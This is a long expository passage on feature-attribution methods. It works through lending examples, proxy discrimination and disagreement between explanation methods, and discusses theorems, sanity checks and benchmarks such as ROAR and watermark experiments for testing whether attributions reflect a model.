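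Suppose a lender approves applicants with log-odds of at least 0. The model starts every applicant at 0.5 and subtracts 1 for those who live in certain districts. It is never given anyone's ethnicity. Two ethnic groups of equal size apply, and 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B live in those districts. The lender therefore approves 20 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B.

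Adding ethnicity to the table wouldn't make the attributions more revealing if the model ignored the new column. The marginal rule would give ethnicity zero for every applicant, like the unused late fee in the earlier example, but that wouldn't show that the model treats the groups alike. The conditional rule would give a refused member of group A −0.15 for ethnicity and −0.35 for district. These scores draw attention to the connection but can't distinguish this model from one that uses ethnicity directly. Conditional evidence could miss the problem altogether, because ethnicity adds no information and gets zero if the other columns completely reveal it.

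The bank's worked example also contains a possible proxy for age. The age of the oldest credit account accounted for 59 per cent of the first applicant's gap, and a 22-year-old can't have 20 years of credit history. A notice that gives "length of credit history" as the main reason would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the model puts young applicants at an unjustified disadvantage.

A small attribution to a protected characteristic doesn't rule out discrimination either. If a model subtracts 0.05 from the log-odds of every woman, sex will almost never be among the principal reasons for a denial. Yet every woman who misses the cutoff by less than 0.05 would have been approved without that subtraction. A model can also spread a large disadvantage across many proxy columns, none of which receives a large attribution.

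A more direct test is to compare approval rates between groups, and then check whether people with the same score repay equally often. A difference in approval rates alone doesn't prove that a model is unfair, because the groups may differ in income or debt, but it does show auditors where to look, which attributions of zero cannot. Many lenders lack the data for this test. Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages, so auditors often have to guess group membership from names and addresses.

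US law also now restricts such differences less. Under the effects test, a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its results for a group, even if the lender never used the protected characteristic. Shanklin and colleagues report that a final rule in 2026 removed this test from Regulation B but kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. They note that notices mainly discourage this direct kind of discrimination. In the example of the two groups, every refused applicant would receive the same accurate reason, her district, and could not tell from her notice that the lender had refused four-fifths of one group and one-fifth of the other.

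## Why do methods disagree about the same prediction?

In the lending examples, the leading reason for a refusal sometimes changed when the comparison group changed. Changing the explanation method can have the same effect, even when every calculation is correct. Suppose a lender computes

score = min(a, 3) + 0.5b,

where a is an applicant's years in her job and b is her savings in thousands of dollars. Years beyond the third earn nothing. An applicant with a = 5 and b = 4 scores 3 + 2 = 5.

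| Calculation | Years in job | Savings | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 | Savings |
| Contributions from a baseline of (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | Years in job |
| Contributions from a baseline of (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | Savings |

The gradient measures the effect of small changes from where she is now. More time in the job would add nothing, while another thousand dollars in savings would add half a point. The second row compares her with someone who has just started work and has no savings. The third compares her with someone who has two years in the job and no savings. The rows measure different things, so they conflict only if someone reads them all as measuring which input mattered most.

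The formula is short and public, and its two features don't interact. So neither a complicated model nor the need to divide a joint effect explains why the methods disagree here.

### How often practitioners meet disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all ignored differences in the raw values, because the methods use different scales. They compared the top features, their order and their signs. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

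Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

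The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One uses a rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. For the first two rows of the table above, with k = 2, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0. Sign agreement is ½ because the gradient for the years feature is zero.

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods (gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP) to four datasets. COMPAS covers 4,937 criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. Of the other two, one contains news articles and the other photographs. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement they found.

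On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, perhaps because it has 20 features and COMPAS has seven. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

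For photographs, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same large regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Some of the agreement on COMPAS is automatic, because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three. Feature agreement therefore cannot fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average 0.71.

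Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity because each method has more difficulty finding the true explanation. This may explain some of the disagreement, but the same pairs of gradient methods also disagreed on logistic regression, whose log-odds are linear in the inputs. The likelier cause there is that some methods report slopes and others report contributions, which can rank features differently in any linear model.

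In a separate study, 25 people, about half of them academics, compared explanations of the COMPAS network. When the explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time and gradient times input 7 per cent of the time. Their main reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33 per cent), a better match with intuition (32 per cent), and the view that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent). Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

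The study is small, but none of the three main reasons concerns what the user wanted to find out. Choosing by intuition is also risky when looking for faults in a model, because an explanation that correctly reveals an unexpected fault will look wrong.

### Different neighbourhoods

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain the disagreement mathematically. They show that eight methods all approximate the model with a linear one on altered copies of the input, and use the linear model's coefficients as the attributions. The methods differ in which copies they use, called the neighbourhood, and in the loss, which measures how well the linear model matches either the original model's outputs or its slopes.

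In the capped example, with zero standing for an absent feature, the eight methods give these scores:

| Method | Neighbourhood | Matches | Years in job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny noise around the applicant | Slopes | 0 | 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | Wider noise | Slopes | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| C-LIME | Wider noise | Outputs | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | All features scaled down very slightly | Slopes | 0 | 2 |
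| Integrated Gradients | All features scaled down by every factor from 1 to 0 | Slopes | 3 | 2 |
| Occlusion | One feature set to zero | Outputs | 3 | 2 |
| LIME | Random sets of features set to zero | Outputs | 3 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP | The same, with Shapley weights | Outputs | 3 | 2 |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise instead of switching features off. The noise for SmoothGrad and C-LIME has a standard deviation of 2 here, so about 16 per cent of the noisy copies have fewer than three years in the job. For those copies, another year would still earn a point.

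The account fits the COMPAS results, where the methods that add noise agreed with each other but disagreed with those that scale the input down. Han and colleagues found the same split in a network that predicts countries' life expectancy. Their framework doesn't cover DeepLIFT or Grad-CAM.

They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as that of the best linear approximation to the whole model. For example, a zero slope for years in the job is exactly right for anyone with more than three years, but it overestimates the score by 3 points for someone who has just started. If the model itself is linear, the best linear approximation has no error, so the theorem sets no minimum error above zero.

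To choose among the methods, Han and colleagues propose that an explanation of a linear model should return its coefficients. With continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do so, while the other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend the first three for continuous features, or versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input that leave out this multiplication. For yes-or-no features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.

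Han and colleagues' rule assumes the user wants slopes. The refused applicant in the original loan example wanted to know why her score was low, so she needed her debt ratio's contribution of −1.8 rather than its coefficient of −1.2. The rule is a reasonable check on a method meant to recover the formula, but a poor reason to prefer slopes in an adverse action notice.

### Five choices and a checklist

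Sarpong and Commey organise the differences between methods around five choices:

| Choice | What it settles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | Marginal or conditional rule |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | Black image, average applicant |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Straight line, coarse-to-fine path |
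| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME's random copies |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network | Rules for layer-wise relevance propagation |

When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that both explain the same output and use the same features. The next steps are to compare the methods' value functions and baselines, then to measure each method's approximation error by running it with a larger budget. They recommend reporting a real disagreement only if all of this matches.

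They also state that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. This seems too strict. In the capped example, gradient times input gives years a score of 0 and Integrated Gradients gives it 3. The two methods would agree in a linear model with a baseline of zero, so the difference means that the slope for years changes somewhere between zero and five. A developer could use this comparison as a quick test for saturation.

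Their checklist asks anyone who publishes attributions to report ten things:

1. the model and the output explained, such as a probability or a logit;
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores for display;
3. the reference;
4. the value function or perturbation distribution;
5. the path, or the way of sampling sets of features;
6. the axioms that the method satisfies and those it doesn't;
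7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the estimated error;
8. whether the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. known failures that might apply.

In an illustration for a credit model, the first five items take a few lines: boosted trees, the probability of default, 14 columns, 1,000 reference records, and the marginal rule computed exactly by TreeSHAP. The last item is a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71.

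A completed checklist would make many disagreements easy to trace, but it wouldn't show that the reference was suitable. A lender could fill in every item and still have picked the comparison group that gave the most convenient reasons.

### When methods agree and the user still can't tell

Agreement between methods can mislead as well. Suppose the lender might be using any of three rules for years in the job:

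| Rule | Points at 0 years | Points at 5 years | Effect of a sixth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6a | 0 | 3 | +0.6 |
| min(a, 3) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| min(a, 8 − a) | 0 | 3 | −1 |

With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give years in the job a score of 3 under every rule. The applicant can't tell from that score whether another year would help her, harm her or make no difference.

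Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a user who sees the attributions for one input and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved within a set distance of its present value while the others stayed fixed. The theorem has four conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness, measured from the average output over the baseline.
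- The method is linear in a limited sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.
- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

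No rule that uses only the attributions can beat a coin toss in the worst case at deciding between two behaviours, such as whether the output rises or falls with a feature. The rule's lowest success rate on any rising model and its lowest success rate on any falling model add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves (½ + ½). The proof uses the same idea as the three lending rules. Whatever the model does near the input, changing its behaviour further away can give the feature any chosen score.

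Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where an applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve her result. A positive score doesn't guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output. The other is the search for spurious features, where a developer wants to know whether the output reacts to a feature at all. The output may react to a feature even if its score is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect.

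The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that such inferences usually fail. To test ordinary networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and ten on each of three image datasets. They changed single features by up to 10 per cent of their range and checked whether the attributions could be used to predict the change in output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The image tests changed single pixels, so a map might still correctly locate a larger region such as the mouth.

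The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, and would do so even if all such methods agreed. Surveys sometimes describe it loosely. Sarpong and Commey say it shows that no method can satisfy a short list of intuitive properties at once, which makes disagreement unavoidable, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity.

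Scores from complete and linear methods are still correct as contributions relative to their baseline. If the model is linear, they also show how it responds to changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can detect sensitivity perfectly for small enough changes, a task on which complete and linear methods may do no better than guessing.

For larger changes, the user can query the model directly. To find out whether a sixth year would help, the lender only has to run the model with a = 6. If there is a limit on how sharply the model's output can change, random queries near the input can detect an effect without false alarms, and the chance of missing one shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows. This takes many queries when many features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 to detect, with over 90 per cent reliability,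 whether a model reacts to slight changes in a ten-pixel watermark.

### Choosing, averaging or simplifying

The most convincing way to resolve a disagreement is to decide first which question to answer. Answering "Would another year help?" takes one query to the model, while answering "Why did she score higher than a new starter with no savings?" requires contributions measured from a baseline of (0, 0). Some questions are still too vague, such as a request for the "principal reasons" for a refusal, which doesn't specify which borderline applicants to use for comparison or how to divide a joint effect. If several defensible choices give different leading reasons, an analyst can at least report the disagreement.

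Averaging several explanations helps when they estimate the same quantity with independent random errors, as repeated runs of LIME do. Averaging over references can also make sense. For example, the applicant's contributions of (3, 2) and (1, 2) average to (2, 2), which are her exact contributions relative to a group where half the people have no years in the job, half have two, and nobody has savings.

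Averaging different kinds of score makes much less sense. The gradient of (0, 0.5) and the contributions of (3, 2) average to (1.5, 1.25), which mixes points per unit with points. Counting how often each input ranks first avoids this mismatch, but the result depends on which methods are included. Among the eight methods in the earlier table, years and savings each rank first four times, so leaving out any one method would break the tie. Averaging also can't supply information that every method lacks. The average of the complete methods is 3 under all three lending rules, so it doesn't show the direction of the next year's effect.

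A related proposal is to average over models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair) at once. Suppose that two equally accurate models use age and years employed in opposite proportions. If the lender retrains and gets the other model, a ranking that orders the two features and follows each model must change. Averaging over many models gives a steadier ranking, which is useful for learning about the data but may not describe the one model that refused the applicant.

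*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adding agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so developers can control how much disagreement they accept. This could help if it makes the model simpler around the inputs that matter. However, agreement alone is a weak goal, because methods can agree on a score of 3 under three rules with opposite effects.

Using a simpler model addresses more of the problem. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single explanation gives no tangible information about a model unless we can assume that the model is simple or that its explanations are stable for nearby inputs. In a linear model, the coefficients show how any change in the inputs affects the output, and anyone with the formula can see why two explanations rank the features differently.

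Using a linear model may sacrifice little accuracy on loan applications. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments on German Credit, logistic regression classified 74 per cent of test applicants correctly, against 75 per cent for a random forest, 70 per cent for a neural network and 69 per cent for boosted trees. With only 200 test applicants, these differences are slight. A linear model of raw pixels is much less realistic for facial expressions, because what a pixel indicates depends on the pixels around it.

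## How can one test whether an attribution reflects the model?

Anyone who has the formula of a linear loan model can check its attributions by hand. A network that classifies faces has no such formula, so people tend to judge its saliency maps by eye. A map that highlights the mouth of a smiling face seems right because a person would look there too.

A procedure that doesn't use the network at all can produce a picture as convincing as a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps of photographs with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter's output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. It also often highlighted regions that seemed relevant to the class, because a picture of an object's edges usually shows the object.

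Comparing a map with annotators' outline of the object has a similar weakness. Sarpong and Commey point out that a map can match the outline perfectly even if the network depends on something outside the object. A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model's behaviour.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if an attribution map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are randomized. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values layer by layer, from the output back to the input. After each step, they recomputed the map and measured its similarity to the original.

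Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. A developer using one of these unchanged maps to look for faults would see the same picture if the network had learned nothing.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird in a photograph after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the researchers kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape whatever the weights are.

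In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit. In the Integrated Gradients map, many attributions changed sign but the digit remained clearly visible, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake this map for a legitimate one.

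Later work disputed how much these tests prove. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that Integrated Gradients passes if the test keeps the signs of the attribution scores and fails if it discards them. It also cites findings that the same method can pass or fail depending on the task and the network.

Their own main objection is that noise does very well. The test often measures similarity with the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which for two patches A and B includes the factor

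(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C),

where C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two identical patches have a covariance of 1, so the factor is 1. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of 0, so the factor is about 0.005, which the test counts as an excellent result. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their success may have nothing to do with the weights.

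Binder and colleagues also object that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so an accurate map must leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In a network with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate map should change little.

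These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even when every layer was randomized.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

Deletion tests alter the input instead of the model. Let s(x) be the score of the predicted class and R the set of features that an explanation ranks highest. Two common measures are

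comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R).

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important features should lower the score, and low sufficiency, because those features alone should keep the score high. Deletion and insertion curves repeat these measurements as the number of features grows. Kim and colleagues used them to compare paths for Integrated Gradients.

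The result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted features. Suppose an expression classifier recognises anger by a dark eyebrow. Painting the eyebrow black changes the prediction very little, so a map that correctly highlights it scores poorly. Painting it light grey could change the prediction, in which case the same map scores well. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), which covers both deletion and insertion, argues that the ranking of methods is highly sensitive to the replacement. A test that paints pixels black also tends to favour Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, since both treat black pixels as absent.

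A face with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's score may fall because of the hole itself rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

Binder and colleagues tried to limit this problem by replacing patches with blurred copies of themselves. In their test, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation does well here despite failing the randomisation test, probably because its maps trace the object, which the network depends on. Hiding the highlighted parts therefore lowers the score whether or not the map contains any information about the network. Srinivas and Fleuret found that a map borrowed from another network beat a network's own map, which suggests the same weakness in the test.

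*Feature salience* raises a different objection, that deletion tests reward methods that credit suppressors. In the earlier pay example, the model subtracts a one-off bonus from last month's pay, so deleting the bonus changes the prediction. Rewarding that credit is correct if the user wants to know which features the model uses, and is a fault only if the user wants to know which features are informative about the outcome.

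### Deleting and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) deals with unfamiliar inputs by training again. The procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Rank the features of every image by attribution.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 10 per cent, in all training and test images.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
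4. Record their accuracy, then repeat with larger shares.

The new networks were trained on damaged images, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information that the rest of the image could not replace. Sarpong and Commey describe a comparison with random removal, in which removing the pixels that a good ranking places highest should reduce accuracy more than removing pixels at random.

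*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With rankings from Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Rankings from Grad-CAM and some other methods did much better.

These results don't necessarily mean that Integrated Gradients misdescribed the original network. The original paper on ROAR acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every feature in a redundant set has been removed. For example, the lender's model subtracts 40 points for a missed payment and ignores the late fee that always accompanies it. A model retrained without missed payments can use the late fees instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then suggest that missed payments were unimportant, although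 the original model used nothing else. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general point that ROAR indicates which features matter in the dataset more than it measures a particular model.

ROAR is also biased towards blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). The CIFAR-10 experiment hints at this, since smoothing one method's maps raised its score to the level of Grad-CAM's. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can often infer scattered missing pixels from those around them. It can't do this when ROAR follows a smooth map and removes a whole block.

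### How two tests can reverse a ranking

Infidelity checks the numbers in an explanation as well as the order of the features. Let φ be the list of attributions and I a list of the amounts by which an alteration reduces each feature. The explanation predicts that the score will fall by φ·I, the sum of each attribution times its feature's reduction. Then

infidelity = average over alterations of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²,

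so lower is better and 0 means that every prediction was right.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict one another. Their example can be adapted to a lender that scores applicants on four yes-or-no conditions. An applicant meets all four, and removing a condition means changing it to "no".

| Conditions she meets | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 20 |
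| B, C and D | 8 |
| A, C and D | 17 |
| A, B and D | 18 |
| A, B and C | 19 |
| A and B | 1 |
| B and C | 7 |
| C and D | 6 |
| A and D | 5 |

Removing one condition at a time lowers the score by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. Infidelity here averages over these four removals, and the other two measures use each explanation's top two conditions.

| Attributions of A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
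|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation best. The list 12, 3, 2, 1 exactly matches the effect of each single removal, so its infidelity is 0. But it has the worst sufficiency, because keeping only A and B gives a score of just 1. The list 2, 4, 3, 1 does better than 2, 1, 4, 3 on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness.

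Infidelity also depends on which alterations the test uses. If the test removes features in pairs (A and B, B and C, C and D, or A and D), the infidelity of the attributions 12, 3, 2, 1 rises from 0 to about 89. Those attributions predict a fall of 3 when C and D are both removed, but the score falls by 19.

### What a faithfulness test has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues describe such tests by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments. They fit eight published measures into this scheme, including the five below.

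| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Alterations from a chosen distribution | Squared error of the predicted change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size, replaced | Predicted change paired with actual change | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | Fall in the score | Only one comparison |
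| Area over the perturbation curve | Top features replaced, in ever larger sets | Fall in the score | Average |
| Sufficiency | Everything but the top features removed | How little the score falls | Only one comparison |

Doubling the attributions to 24, 6, 4, 2 shows why the assessment and the combination matter. With the original single removals, infidelity rises from 0 to 39.5 because every predicted change is now twice the true one. Faithfulness correlation stays at 1 because the predicted changes are still proportional to the true ones. An applicant who only needs the order of the conditions could still use the doubled list, but it would mislead one who reads the numbers as points.

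Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but accuracy can only be judged against a specific claim, and a list of numbers leaves the claim unspecified. The list could be read as a prediction of the effect of removing each feature, or as a way to identify a few features that are sufficient for the model's prediction. In their view, the intended use should determine which claim is meant, as in their analysis of refusal notices.

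That account is convincing for the four conditions, where every score is known exactly. With photographs, some of the disagreement may be measurement error, because a strange replacement can distort any test. Sarpong and Commey report that several popular measures correlate only weakly across methods and that some depend strongly on poorly documented settings. The three-part description also leaves out ROAR, which changes the model as well as the input.

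### Watermarks and brightness

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building data where they know which inputs matter. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text, in which researchers plant a word that reveals the class, verify that the trained model uses it, and then check whether the explanations rank it near the top. The verification is essential because a model may not use the word even though it reveals the class.

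*Feature salience* uses planted watermarks to ask whether attributions follow what is informative for the task or what is merely conspicuous. Its data are 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The researchers laid a translucent logo with text over the upper part of some photographs and trained convolutional networks in three settings:

- Informative: the watermark is on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats.
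- Uninformative: it is on half of each.
- Absent: it is on none.

They trained 25 networks in each setting and tested them on all three kinds of data. The scores below give the probability that a network rates a random dog photograph as more likely to show a dog than a random cat photograph.

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermarks | Tested with uninformative watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
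|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the informative setting used the watermark, since they performed much worse when it stopped indicating the class. If attributions reflected this, they should give the watermark much more credit in those networks than in the ones trained with an uninformative watermark.

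To check, the researchers added the watermark to every test photograph and compared the maps with and without it. They divided the average absolute attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was typically about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, regardless of what the network had learned. They also calculated how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained. The figures below cover the networks from the informative and uninformative settings.

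| Method | Explained by presence of the watermark in the test image | Explained by whether it was informative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, ε rule | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ rule | 67% | 3% |
| Edge filter | 39% | 0% |
| Raw pixel values | 51% | 0% |

Deconvolution is related to guided backpropagation, Gradient SHAP averages gradients over several baselines, and the αβ rule weights positive and negative contributions separately. The last two rows are controls that ignore the network. The edge filter, a discrete Laplace filter, compares each pixel with its neighbours. Its maps resembled those of the five methods and also highlighted the watermark.

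The researchers then reversed the colour code, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and repeated the experiment. The pictures and the networks' accuracy were essentially the same. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε rule, the bright watermark now received less credit than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same, except in networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible shift. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still gave the watermark more. The drop in credit under the other methods fits the earlier point about multiplying by the input, because a bright pixel has a value near zero in the new code and so gets little credit.

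In a second experiment, the researchers changed the brightness of whole photographs, using 15,000 of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the first setting, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. In the second, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the third, they gave all the photographs the same distribution of brightness. The networks from the first setting scored 0.97 on similar data but only 0.64 when brightness no longer indicated the class. The researchers then measured the share of attribution given to the lightness channel, as opposed to hue and saturation. For every method except deconvolution, brighter photographs got a higher share and darker ones a lower share in all three settings, although darkness was just as informative as brightness.

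Deconvolution came closest to the desired behaviour. It attributed slightly more influence to lightness for both darkened and brightened photographs when brightness had been informative in training, and showed no noticeable difference otherwise.

*Feature salience* concludes that conspicuous features dominate these maps, largely independently of the model. The evidence against using the maps to detect shortcuts is strong, but "independently of the model" may be an overstatement. Networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermark influenced their predictions even though it was uninformative. A map that highlights it for those networks could be accurate. The researchers also discarded the signs of the attributions, which changed more with the weights than any other part of the map in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. They used one type of network, with default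 settings for each method. A more direct test of faithfulness would measure how much the watermark changes each network's output and compare that change with the watermark's attribution.

The study casts doubt on a well-known success of layer-wise relevance propagation, in which researchers used the method to find a photographer's watermark that gave away the class in a horse-or-car task. The model did use the watermark as a shortcut, but the map might have highlighted it even if the model had not relied on it. It is therefore worth removing a highlighted watermark to see whether the prediction changes.

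### A benchmark on tables

Katakam compared five methods on artificial tables, where the correct answers are also known. Katakam, who works at the personal-finance company Credit Karma, proposed one of the five methods, AGOP-IxG, and designed and ran the test.

AGOP-IxG averages the outer product of each gradient with itself over the training data, which gives a matrix similar to a covariance matrix. It keeps only the directions whose strength is at least 1 per cent of the strongest. Suppose the gradients for two training cases are (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1). The directions have strengths of 4 and 0.01, so the method drops the second feature. If a new applicant's gradient is (2, 0.5), the filter turns it into (8, 0), and the second feature receives an attribution of zero even though it affects her score. The filter can therefore remove something unusual about one applicant along with the noise.

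AGOP-IxG had the highest rank correlations in the earlier comparison. The table below gives the other two measures. "Top features" is the share of the truly most important columns that a method also ranked at the top. "Noise" is the share of credit that went to irrelevant columns, so lower is better.

| Method | Top features: linear | Non-linear | Interactions | Noise: linear | Non-linear | Interactions |
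|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.514 | 0.521 | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.515 | 0.478 | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.915 | 0.423 | 0.367 | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.685 | 0.441 | 0.463 | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| Gradient times input | 0.643 | 0.440 | 0.467 | 0.299 | 0.461 | 0.536 |

Spreading credit evenly over all 20 columns would give the noise columns 0.75 of it in the first two tasks and 0.70 in the third. LIME did little better on the non-linear tasks. AGOP-IxG had the least noise throughout, as its filter is designed to ensure. But the network had probably learned to use some of the noise columns, so low noise doesn't establish that the method describes the network best.

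Katakam also ran ROAR on two real datasets, one on adults' incomes and one on credit card defaults. He averaged each method's attributions over the training cases (only 500 for LIME, because fitting it to each case is slow), replaced the highest-ranked columns with their means, and retrained the model. He scored each method by the area under the accuracy curve as the share of removed columns rises from 0 to 50 per cent, where lower is better.

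| Method | Income | Credit card default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

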